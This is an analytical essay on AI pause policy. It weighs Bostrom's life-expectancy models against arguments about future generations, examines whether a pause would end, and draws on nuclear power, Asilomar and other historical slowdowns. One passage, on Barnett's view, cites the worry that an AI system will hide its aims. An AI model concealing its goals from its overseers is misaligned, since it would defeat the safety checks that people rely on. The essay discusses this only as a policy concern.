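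Bans also raise a problem of consent. A worldwide ban would overrule an 80-year-old who would accept the risk, even though that person has as much at stake as a 20-year-old who would not. A vote seems a reasonable way to settle this, although it would probably favour the young, since half the world is under about 31.

Häggström also argues that Bostrom misdescribes what people want. He thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. That is a guess, and people may underrate long life until they are old. Bostrom cites research on hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf expected them to give up more. But patients who value staying alive this much may still not want to gamble everyone else's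 lives.

In the thread, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed and retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. Häggström accuses Bostrom himself of doing this. Bostrom called Kulveit's prediction plausible and said he has no particular talent for staying on message. He also said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, and worth working out separately for that reason.

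Another reader applied the same reasoning to the Middle Ages. If people then had 30 years left on average, they should have staked everyone's life on any plan that offered more than a 2% chance of living for 1,400 years, and we would probably not exist. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally, citing their debts as evidence. The reader answered that nearly any politician would still be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. That seems right, and most people appear to give future generations some weight, though much less than *Astronomical Waste* did.

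The sharpest objection in the thread relies on a footnote where Bostrom says the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A reader imagined a machine that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Expected life would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than 40, so by the first model's standard we should switch it on. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer this machine to one with a 97% chance of killing everybody, because the survivors could rebuild.

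Bostrom gave three answers.

- He said the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy, and it would be highly misleading to conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable.
- He suggested that going out and killing people may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers are the same.
- He added that a lottery gives everyone equal chances but leaves a few people with centuries and the rest with nothing, and some people object to unequal results as well as unequal chances.

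The first answer is correct but limited, because the reader made the same argument against the later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. The second answer is weaker than it sounds, since launching a system that may kill everyone is itself an act. The third has some force, because nobody gains from anyone else's death when everyone faces the same fate. But this helps only if extinction is no worse than the separate deaths it involves, which the reader denies.

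The same reader worried that the advice would never lead to a launch. If people decide today to wait three years, then next year's people, with just as long to live, may decide to wait three more. The formula avoids this as long as research continues, because the risk is lower next year and the best delay is then a year shorter. The problem would arise if research stalled, or if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

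Another objection is that Bostrom barely considers how likely we are to live longer without superintelligence. In his model, if death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 when AGI became possible, the best pause in the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 to about 6 years, so someone more hopeful about medicine should be more willing to wait. But he doesn't estimate the chance of such a medical advance. He wrote in the thread that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he takes as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible.

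### Whose interests count

Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which were the subject of *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom estimated there that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose that the stars could support people for a billion years, each equally valuable. A 1% chance of losing it all is then as bad, on average, as losing 1% of the time, or 10 million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so the real figure is higher. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses one part in five billion of the future's value, which gives 50 million years.

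The two papers are consistent because they count different people. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if only existing people mattered, extinction would mean each of us lost about 40 years of life, which he thought terrible but comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. He gave speed much more weight if some of us might live long enough to enjoy the far future, and the 2026 paper calculates how much.

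The same formula can show the difference. On the impersonal view, an individual's death does not end what matters, so m0 becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity's future. Suppose this chance is 0.1%, the illustrative figure from the first section, and that a successful launch would eliminate it. Suppose also that research again removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. Damon Binder published a simple model of this kind in 2021.

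| Risk if launched today | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay for all future people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |

People who care only about themselves should launch when the risk is 18.6%, and people who give all future generations equal weight should wait until it is about 0.9%. A percentage point of safety could justify a delay of at most 10 million years, but even the longer delays are far shorter than that if research makes steady progress. If research removed only 0.1% of the risk each year, people who weigh all generations equally should launch immediately at a 20% risk. On either view, a long wait makes sense only if it reduces the risk enough.

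Few people hold either view in pure form. The reader who found the typing error asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk today is 20%, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls to about 6%. Those people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. A small concern for the future changes the answer so much because, in the model, waiting a little too long reduces life expectancy only slightly, while the risk keeps falling.

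### Growth and the time of perils

Economists have mostly studied the trade-off between growth and survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He asks how long society should run it before switching it off. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of happiness, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people about 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster, society should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%.

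Jones's rule is to stop when a year's growth no longer outweighs that year's risk. In his example, a year of life is at first worth six times a year's spending, so a 1% risk of death is as bad as losing 6% of spending, while AI adds 10%. As people grow richer, they have more to lose, so the same growth justifies less risk. Longer lives change the result, because extra years do not lose their value as fast as extra money. Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces death rates. Bostrom's high numbers therefore come mainly from the promise of long life, and someone who expects AI to make us rich but not to cure ageing should be far more cautious.

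In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argues for speed on grounds that don't depend on the interests of people now alive. He suggests that we live in a "time of perils", when humanity can build weapons that could destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Richer people value another year of life more than another purchase, so they spend more on protecting themselves. Faster growth could therefore end the dangerous period sooner. If the risk were 0.1% a year, shortening the period from 100 years to 50 would cut the total risk from about 10% to about 5%.

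This is the best economic support for the claim that caution can raise existential risk. It works for dangers that persist from year to year, like nuclear war. It is weaker for a danger that comes from one invention, since reaching the invention sooner does not make it safer and leaves less time to prepare. Superintelligence seems to be mostly that kind of danger. Even so, Aschenbrenner gives a good reason not to slow the whole economy in order to slow AI.

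The chance that a pause never ends can matter even more than these yearly dangers. On the impersonal view, it belongs in the formula with the background risk, because either could deprive humanity of its future. Suppose that each year of waiting adds a 0.5% chance that people give up superintelligence for good, and that this would be as bad as extinction. The best delay for all future people falls from 29 years to about 12 if the risk today is 20%, and from 16 years to none if it is 5%.

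## The argument that a pause would never end

The 0.5% in that example is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Much of the accelerationist case depends on that figure, because on the impersonal view humanity loses very little of its potential if a pause ends. Anyone who calls a pause an existential risk has to explain why the people living under it would never lift it.

### The debate of September 2023

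In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. That September, the Effective Altruism Forum ran a series of essays on whether to pause. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal limits with no fixed end date that hold advanced AI back for more than ten years.

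Barnett says such limits need not last forever, so his figure is not the chance of permanent relinquishment. He separately discusses how relinquishment could become permanent if a stable world regime came to see a lack of new technology as natural and desirable, until some other disaster killed everyone centuries later. He does not consider this particularly plausible.

He sees three ways to get an indefinite pause. Governments could write one into law, as many have for human cloning. They could extend a temporary one, as Germany did after it suspended nuclear power for three months in 2011. Or they could keep advanced AI legal but demand so much of developers that nobody manages to build it. He thinks extension is the likely default. He doubts that companies could prove a system safe even in decades if the law required it, because the main worry is that an AI system will hide its aims. People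 who want to protect jobs, or who like things as they are, may also take over a pause that safety researchers started.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Researchers learn to make AI systems do what people intend by testing real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and she thinks they did poor work before 2020, when they had no general systems to test. She also expects developers to move to countries with looser rules. Chips would keep improving during the pause. If their performance for a given price doubles every two and a half years, it rises 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If a government then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use this accumulated computing power, called a hardware overhang, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct its faults.

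Her point about research was stronger in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4 to study. A pause today would leave them with far more capable systems. Her point about hardware still holds, but an overhang does no harm until the pause ends, and she expects progress in other countries to force it to end. So her main worry is different from Barnett's, which is that a pause would never end.

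Barnett argues that if everyone can see that ending a pause would cause a jump in AI capabilities, governments may be afraid to lift it and may extend it instead, which makes the eventual jump bigger. They could avoid this by lifting the pause in steps. If a cap on the computing power used in training doubled every year after a ten-year pause, developers would work through the 16-fold backlog in about seven years. Belrose doubts that governments would lift a pause in such an orderly way.

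David Manheim, who wrote another of the essays, accused Belrose of attacking a straw man. He wanted lasting international rules that forbid dangerous systems and allow any that experts find safe, not a temporary halt in a few countries. He added that nuclear treaties had mostly contained the bomb without creating a world dictatorship. Belrose replied that she thought a global pause was very unlikely to happen. She also put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if one did work.

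Manheim's rules would amount to permanent relinquishment if nobody could ever satisfy them. He conceded that the bar for proving safety was higher than anything people then thought feasible. That is close to Barnett's third route, in which the technology stays legal but nobody can build it.

### What it takes to last for ever

If a pause has a 2% chance of ending each year, it has a 36% chance of lasting fifty years, a 13% chance of lasting a century, and about a 0.004% chance of lasting five hundred years. Any pause with a constant yearly chance of ending, however small, will eventually end.

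A pause has a real chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly chance of ending shrinks towards zero fast enough that the chances for all future years add up to a finite total. If that chance starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of itself each year, the pause has about a 36% chance of never ending. Anyone arguing that a pause would never end therefore has to show that it would become harder to lift over time, not just that it would be hard to lift.

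### Habit, stigma and the demand for proof

Bostrom's 2026 paper also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. The last is that the pause never ends. Bostrom imagines governments presenting a pause as a brief moratorium, which then "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He thinks this is less likely if officials impose the pause for practical reasons, and more likely if it comes from a mass movement against AI that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence.

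Stigma could grow with time as researchers retire, students choose other subjects, and a generation grows up thinking that decent people don't build superintelligence.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) writes that the risk of a pause in AI development lasting an extremely long time is low. Grace, who wants to stop dangerous AI soon, compares the worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are "probably not going to forget about it". She also finds it odd to trust present society so much more than future ones.

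Nobody would forget AI, but a ban can also last because people disapprove of what it forbids, as with human cloning. But cloning offers most people very little, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require each generation to turn down cures, wealth and military power. Barnett himself suggests that a country that broke the ban might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined. That temptation would be there every year, and it would probably grow if research made AI look safer.

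Demand for AI's benefits may not be enough to end a pause if the law requires proof of safety. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, Scott Alexander reported an argument that regulation predictably errs towards restriction, usually stopping bad things but stopping good things too. People will blame an official who approves a disastrous system, but few will blame one for a cure that never arrived.

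In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, supports slowing AI. But he objects when advocates ask for a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement before a pause ends, because other dangers continue in the meantime. He would weigh the benefits of each further year against its downsides. He estimates that another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether we count the risks to civilisation or the deaths of people now alive. Under that rule, a pause ends when further research stops reducing the risk much, even if AI is still somewhat dangerous, whereas a pause might never end under a rule that demands proof.

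### "Not today"

People could also keep putting off the launch without any stigma. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests one way this could happen: hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to discount the near future much more steeply than the far future. His example is a swimmer who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain that.

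Suppose people value something t years away at 1/(1 + t) of what it would be worth now. Launching superintelligence would feel like a loss of 6 on the day, because it is frightening, and bring a gain of 10 a year later. Ten years beforehand, the loss counts as 6/11, or 0.55, and the gain as 10/12, or 0.83, so they plan to launch. On the day, the loss counts as 6 and the gain as 10/2, or 5, so they postpone. They will do the same on every later date. People who discounted by the same percentage each year would not change their minds this way.

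Bostrom adds that even perfectly consistent people could keep postponing if those with influence were never very old or very sick, because each new group might have its own reasons to wait.

Continued safety research weakens this worry. Suppose a group of leaders has sixty years left to live, the risk of launching today is 80%, and research removes only 2% of the remaining risk each year. By the basic formula in the previous section, they should wait about thirty years, until the risk is 43%. Successors who also had sixty years left should then launch. The pause would go on forever only if each new group accepted less risk than the last. That could happen if life without superintelligence kept getting longer and richer, because people would have more to lose.

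People can guard against an endless pause by setting the terms for ending it at the start, and the voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose five governments review a pause each year, and each is independently as likely to vote to lift it as to extend it. If lifting the pause takes all five votes, it has about a 3% chance of ending at each review. If extending it takes all five votes, that chance is about 97%. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless people renew it, so the burden falls on those who want to continue. Carlsmith suggests such clauses to stop the institutions that enforce a pause from entrenching themselves. The drawback is that if renewal must be unanimous, one impatient government could end a pause that should continue.

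A company can also set conditions for ending its own pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Geoffrey Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which a single lab stops training, then resumes if the others don't follow. Irving admits that getting companies to agree to this may not be easy, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing.

### Lost momentum

On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, the user wolajacy (2026) made a different argument in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, posted on 30 November 2026. The writer argues that two forces drive AI progress: Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, and investment, which depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. On this view, progress looks exponential only because spending has grown so fast. The writer expects that a pause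 would frighten investors and says it "probably equals an AI winter", a period when money and interest drain away, after which restarting would be difficult. The writer thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

The argument gives a good reason to expect a long delay after even a short pause, but not a permanent one, because according to the post, Moore's law would continue. Barnett reports that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. After ten halvings, or twenty to thirty years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million, which a university could afford, even if nobody improved the algorithms. About 1.5 billion people would die in that time, which matters enormously on a person-affecting view, but humanity would still get superintelligence eventually.

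A defender of wolajacy could reply that Moore's law also depends on money. Chipmakers fund each generation of factories with sales of chips from the previous one, and AI companies now buy a great many chips, so a slump in AI could slow progress in chips. But people want faster chips for other reasons, and AI has recovered from earlier slumps.

A pause also might not cause a winter. Companies that stopped training more powerful models could still sell the ones they have. In Irving's version, the lab moves its researchers to safety work and products instead of dismissing them, so much of the business would survive. And if investors are as nervous as wolajacy believes, they could cause a winter without a pause.

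Lost momentum is more worrying when combined with stigma. Twenty or thirty years without much investment would leave few people with a financial interest in lifting a ban and give the public time to get used to it.

### Nowhere left to build it

A pause in one country cannot keep the world without AI if other countries keep developing it. Belrose says that other countries' progress sets a deadline for lifting the pause, and expects political pressure to build as they catch up. For the leading American labs, that deadline seems to be about six months away. In a LessWrong thread, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a reader pointed out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in October 2026, scored 162 on an index of AI capability, a score that an American model had first beaten in April.

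A single authority with power over every country would remove that deadline. Barnett argues that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, because no existing arrangement could resist the incentive to cheat. Governments cannot even get rid of tax havens, and AI would be worth far more to a country than tax-haven status. Yet Bostrom points out that if the authority did succeed, development could not continue anywhere. In his footnote, he expects competition to prevent postponement in a world of many developers, but not necessarily where a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion, decides the date.

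The facts that lead Barnett to expect a police state also make it hard for one to succeed. In 2023 he estimated that 10²⁴ calculations, perhaps enough to train a human-level system one day, cost about $1 million. He thinks that even if a ban on chip production raised the price of computing tenfold, a decade of hardware progress could bring it back down.

Algorithms improve faster still. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, but a ban on algorithms is much harder to enforce than a ban on data centres. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could hold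 development back for a few years, possibly longer, but that this problem might cause a pause of several decades to fail.

Falling costs make a pause harder to maintain the longer it lasts, so a permanent pause becomes less likely. But they don't make the end of a pause safe. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause holds until people can run superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, at which point nobody can govern it. In the four-number test, that possibility raises the AI risk that remains after slowing but leaves the chance of a permanent pause low.

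Carlsmith also questions the assumption that every country would want to cheat. He imagines two rivals who each think the risk of extinction is 50% if one races ahead alone and 10% if both hold back. As long as one holds back, the other may well prefer to do the same because it does not want to die. If both see it this way, a pause can last without a police state. It would also tend to end when it should, since research that cut the 50% risk to, for example, 12% would make going ahead tempting again. But the arrangement fails as soon as one government decides that the danger isn't real.

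### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, and his comparison shows how much the danger of permanence depends on design.

| Kind of pause | What would end it | How it could become permanent |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer uses up its lead | A rival catches up | Every rival would have to stop as well |
| A government imposes a moratorium | Foreign competition, or a change of policy | Stigma takes hold and other countries copy the ban |
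| Countries agree on a prohibition | A joint decision, or cheating | Enforcement works everywhere and nobody agrees to lift it |

A pause by the leading developer ends by itself when rivals catch up, and it needs no regulator. Bostrom finds both features attractive. If the case for caution is very strong, the first rival to catch up might agree to stop too, but the pause would still end as more competitors arrived. A government moratorium can last longer than it should. A government could instead allow AGI once it meets safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but he doubts that anyone could write sensible criteria precisely enough.

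He thinks an international prohibition is the most likely of the three to turn into permanent relinquishment. Carlsmith points out a further reason. To approve a new system, inspectors would need to see how it works, and America would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass on its secrets. Negotiators may therefore find it easier to agree on a treaty that only forbids things. Such a treaty could stop development but would have no procedure for allowing it to resume.

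The pauses that are least likely to become permanent also buy the least time. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants an immediate pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal, with development resuming as slowly as possible if China is determined to race. Someone who agrees with Lifland about the time needed can't rely on a leading company's head start, and has to accept the risk that a treaty would make the pause permanent.

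Some people would accept a permanent pause, or even aim for one. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a plan for a global pause, "hopefully lasting decades", during which people would either prepare for superintelligence or "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Supporters of the second option could not defend it by saying that delay is not relinquishment, because relinquishment might be what they want.

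### When a delay is only a delay

The reply that a pause would delay AI rather than give it up succeeds if the chance of ending the pause each year does not shrink towards zero. That condition is nearly certain to hold for a pause by one company and likely to hold for a pause by one country. It is also plausible for a treaty that expires unless its members renew it, or that most members can leave, because rivals, cheaper computing and the desire for cures would keep up the pressure to end the pause.

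A pause would never end only if several things happened together. Enforcement would have to reach every country and keep working as AI became cheaper to develop. The decision to restart would have to lie with a body that could always put it off, or depend on a proof that nobody could supply. And people would have to keep fearing AI for generations after the evidence stopped supporting that fear. Each of these is possible, but no pause that a single lab has proposed so far would bring about all of them.

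It can also fail in a way that needs no permanent ban. If the pause has a yearly chance h of ending, and some other catastrophe has a yearly chance b of destroying humanity's future, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is about

b ÷ (b + h)

If b is 0.1%, the illustrative figure used earlier, the chance is about 1% when h is 10%, about 5% when h is 2%, and one in three when h is 0.2%. So a pause that would certainly end some day could still deprive humanity of its future if such pauses typically lasted centuries.

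An accelerationist who relies on Barnett's estimate still has to show that enough indefinite pauses would be permanent. With the figures in the first section, slowing down became the worse choice when the chance of permanence passed about 4.3%. If the chance of a pause becoming indefinite were 30%, the middle of Barnett's range, about one in seven indefinite pauses would have to last for ever to reach that threshold. Barnett gives no reason to think that so many would.

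## What happened when other technologies were slowed

People have slowed or stopped other valuable technologies out of caution, and those cases are the best evidence on whether an AI pause would end. Accelerationists such as Andreessen usually cite nuclear power, saying that people gave it up out of fear and that this did enormous harm. Other restraints ended within a few years.

Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists many examples, from genetically modified food to human cloning. AI Impacts, a research group she helped to found, then studied three cases closely. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

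### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered 42 nuclear reactors in 1973, more than in any other year. They ordered 4 in 1975 and none from 1979 to 2003, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. They cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ever ordered.

Orders for nuclear reactors collapsed four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a reactor core partly melted. Utilities had also cancelled 53 reactors before the accident. Many people blame it for the decline in reactor building, but Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, conclude that other factors together mattered more. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to about 3% after the oil crisis of 1973. Utilities normally kept 15–20% more capacity than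 they needed at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which hurt nuclear plants badly because most of their cost comes before they sell any power. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as 10% of the design finished.

In 1974 utilities put off about half of all nuclear projects. A government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* attributed the delays to worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand.

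### How much of the blame belongs to regulation

Someone who blames regulation can reply that the strict rules also came before Three Mile Island. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) dates the change to about 1970. In the 1971 Calvert Cliffs case, about a plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the regulator had to make its own assessment of each plant's environmental effects. Licensing stopped for 18 months. Construction permits issued before the ruling had taken 14 months on average, and those applied for after it took 33.

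Nuclear reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those from the 1960s, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). The paper singles out rule changes during construction as especially damaging. Yet utilities placed record orders in 1972 and 1973, after the rules had tightened. Either they did not yet know how expensive the new rules would be, or the rules alone were not enough to deter them.

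*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) tried to measure how much of the rise in construction costs was caused by safety rules. It found that reactors of the same design became more expensive as companies built more of them, whereas most industries get cheaper with practice. It then examined the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The paper attributes about 30% of that rise to safety inspections and procedures that slowed work on site, about 30% to research and redesign, and most of the rest to builders becoming less productive for other reasons. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they had no tools or materials.

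The 30% figure is probably too low for regulation as a whole, because engineers redesigned the containment building partly to make it safer, and constant rule changes may have lowered morale. But that building accounts for only 3–4% of a plant's cost, so the figure can't be applied to the whole plant with much confidence.

The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that neither private ownership nor a lack of standard designs can explain why nuclear reactor costs rose in so many countries. France had a state-owned builder and standard designs, yet each new class of reactor cost more. Koomey and Hultman use the same rise in French costs to argue that the reaction to Three Mile Island cannot be the main explanation, because France had no such accident. Both points can be right if many countries tightened their rules in the 1970s. Large reactors may also just be hard to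 build, though South Korea is evidence against that, since it builds them for about a quarter of the American cost.

Most likely, weak demand for electricity ended the boom in reactor orders in 1974 and 1975, and high costs, which regulation raised a good deal, kept it from coming back. A utility that could have built reactors at South Korean prices might well have ordered them again once it needed more power. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* finds that, at recent Western prices, nuclear power could not compete even if governments taxed other power sources for their pollution.

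The long reviews may have made reactors somewhat safer. Benson found that a reactor that took 1% longer to get its operating licence had 0.4% fewer minor safety incidents. If that held for larger differences, a reactor that took twice as long to get its licence would have about a quarter fewer of these incidents. He warns that he cannot prove from his data that the reviews caused the improvement.

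### Deaths from the fuel burned instead

When utilities don't use nuclear power, they mostly burn coal or gas, and the pollution kills people. AI Impacts uses estimates of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power. Americans use about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year. If new reactors supplied a fifth of that, or 800 terawatt-hours, in place of coal, about 20,000 fewer people would die each year. If they replaced gas, about 2,000 fewer would die.

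Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, give a much higher total. They estimate that the worldwide slowdown after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to the loss of 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in America. They say that readers should not take the number literally, and a quick check supports this. The American loss averages about 4 million years of life annually over 35 years. If each person who died of pollution lost ten years of life, that would mean 400,000 American deaths a year, twenty times the highest figure from AI Impacts.

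Makarin and colleagues also found that fossil fuel companies gave more money to American politicians after Chernobyl, and that the politicians who received it voted against nuclear power more often. These companies match the bootleggers in Andreessen's theory, since they profited from a fear that other people sincerely felt. The slowdown also reduced safety, because utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and old reactors have more accidents.

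These death tolls count the deaths from building fewer reactors for any reason, not only caution. If weak demand and high interest rates would have stopped most of the American reactors anyway, regulators can be blamed for only some of the deaths. The toll is still large, and it supports Andreessen's charge that delay kills.

### Germany's exit

Germany gives a cleaner test because its government closed working reactors. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided around 2000 to phase out nuclear power slowly. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, then restored the phase-out in 2011, with a 2022 deadline, after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. The next government kept the last three reactors running for a few extra months when Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices, and they closed on 15 April 2023, as DW's *German politicians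 split as last nuclear plants close* (2023) reported.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Their work also produced an estimate that closing the first half of the reactors killed about 1,100 people a year. According to emLab's *Out of phase*, coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, even after counting the extra wind and solar. Yet 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in 2015.

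Germany's nuclear phase-out gives accelerationists good evidence that voters can keep a harmful restraint in place for a long time. Fukushima is widely remembered, while the people who die from coal smoke are hard to identify. In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed that leaving nuclear power had been a strategic mistake but said "the decision is irreversible", according to Environment Africa Magazine's *Germany's phase-out of nuclear energy irreversible, says Merz* (2026).

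Merz may be wrong even about the old plants. In Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout irreversible but experts disagree* (2026), the nuclear expert Rainer Klute says engineers could still restart some of them for much less than it would cost to build new ones. That becomes less likely as demolition continues, and in October 2025 the energy company RWE blew up two cooling towers at Gundremmingen. But even if Germany can never restart its old reactors, a later government could build new ones.

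Other countries kept building nuclear plants. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. China generated almost no nuclear power in the early 1990s and 488 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. Even America's nuclear output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990, because utilities finished reactors they had already begun.

America is also trying to revive its nuclear industry. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, one of several deals that *The consequences of high SMR operating costs in electricity markets* (2026) describes. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the nuclear regulator. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety specialists writing for the AI Now Institute, fear the overhaul will expose the public to more radiation.

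Caution about nuclear power led to many deaths and lasted for decades in some countries, but humanity did not lose the technology. Accelerationists can still learn from this case that restraint can reinforce itself and become harder to lift. AI Impacts points out that building fewer reactors meant less practice at building them, which kept them expensive, so utilities built even fewer. An AI pause would also lose some expertise, but cheaper chips would make development easier to resume.

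### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. They worried that a bacterium carrying a cancer virus or a new resistance to antibiotics might escape from a laboratory. Researchers in other countries largely complied, although no law required it.

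The pause on some genetic engineering experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs. The American government issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them from 1978 as the feared accidents did not happen. Regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982.

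The rules did delay some researchers. A Harvard team had to take its insulin work to a high-security laboratory in England in 1978, while its rival Genentech avoided the strictest rules by using synthetic DNA. Nobody has shown that the pause itself delayed a treatment by more than a few months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for an AI treaty, cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily agree to prohibit research. Asilomar is at least as good a precedent for lifting a pause, because the people who asked for the pause also planned a meeting to reconsider it.

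In January 2012, researchers who had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the White House suspended federal funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. The suspension affected about twenty projects, and officials soon let roughly half of them continue.

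The White House said the suspension would last until the government had a policy for judging such experiments. The government adopted one in December 2017 and resumed the funding. Laboratories that did not depend on American money could continue throughout. How much harm the suspension did is unknown, because supporters think the research helps people prepare for pandemics and critics think it could start one. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause, to last until officials wrote stricter rules.

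### Supersonic flight, modified crops and cloning

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land because of the loud boom they make. The government had tested public tolerance of the booms in 1964 by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the noise. The ban had no end date. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it and set a noise limit instead.

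Concorde crossed the Atlantic from 1976 until 2003, but only two airlines flew it regularly. It burned a lot of fuel and tickets were very expensive, so it might have failed even without the 1973 US ban on civil supersonic flight over land. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so a company gained nothing by designing a quieter supersonic plane. A noise limit would have protected people on the ground and given engineers a target to meet.

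European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998. In 1999, several said they would block approvals until the European Union had rules on labelling and tracing the crops. The EU adopted the rules in 2003, and approvals resumed in May 2004, after America, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization.

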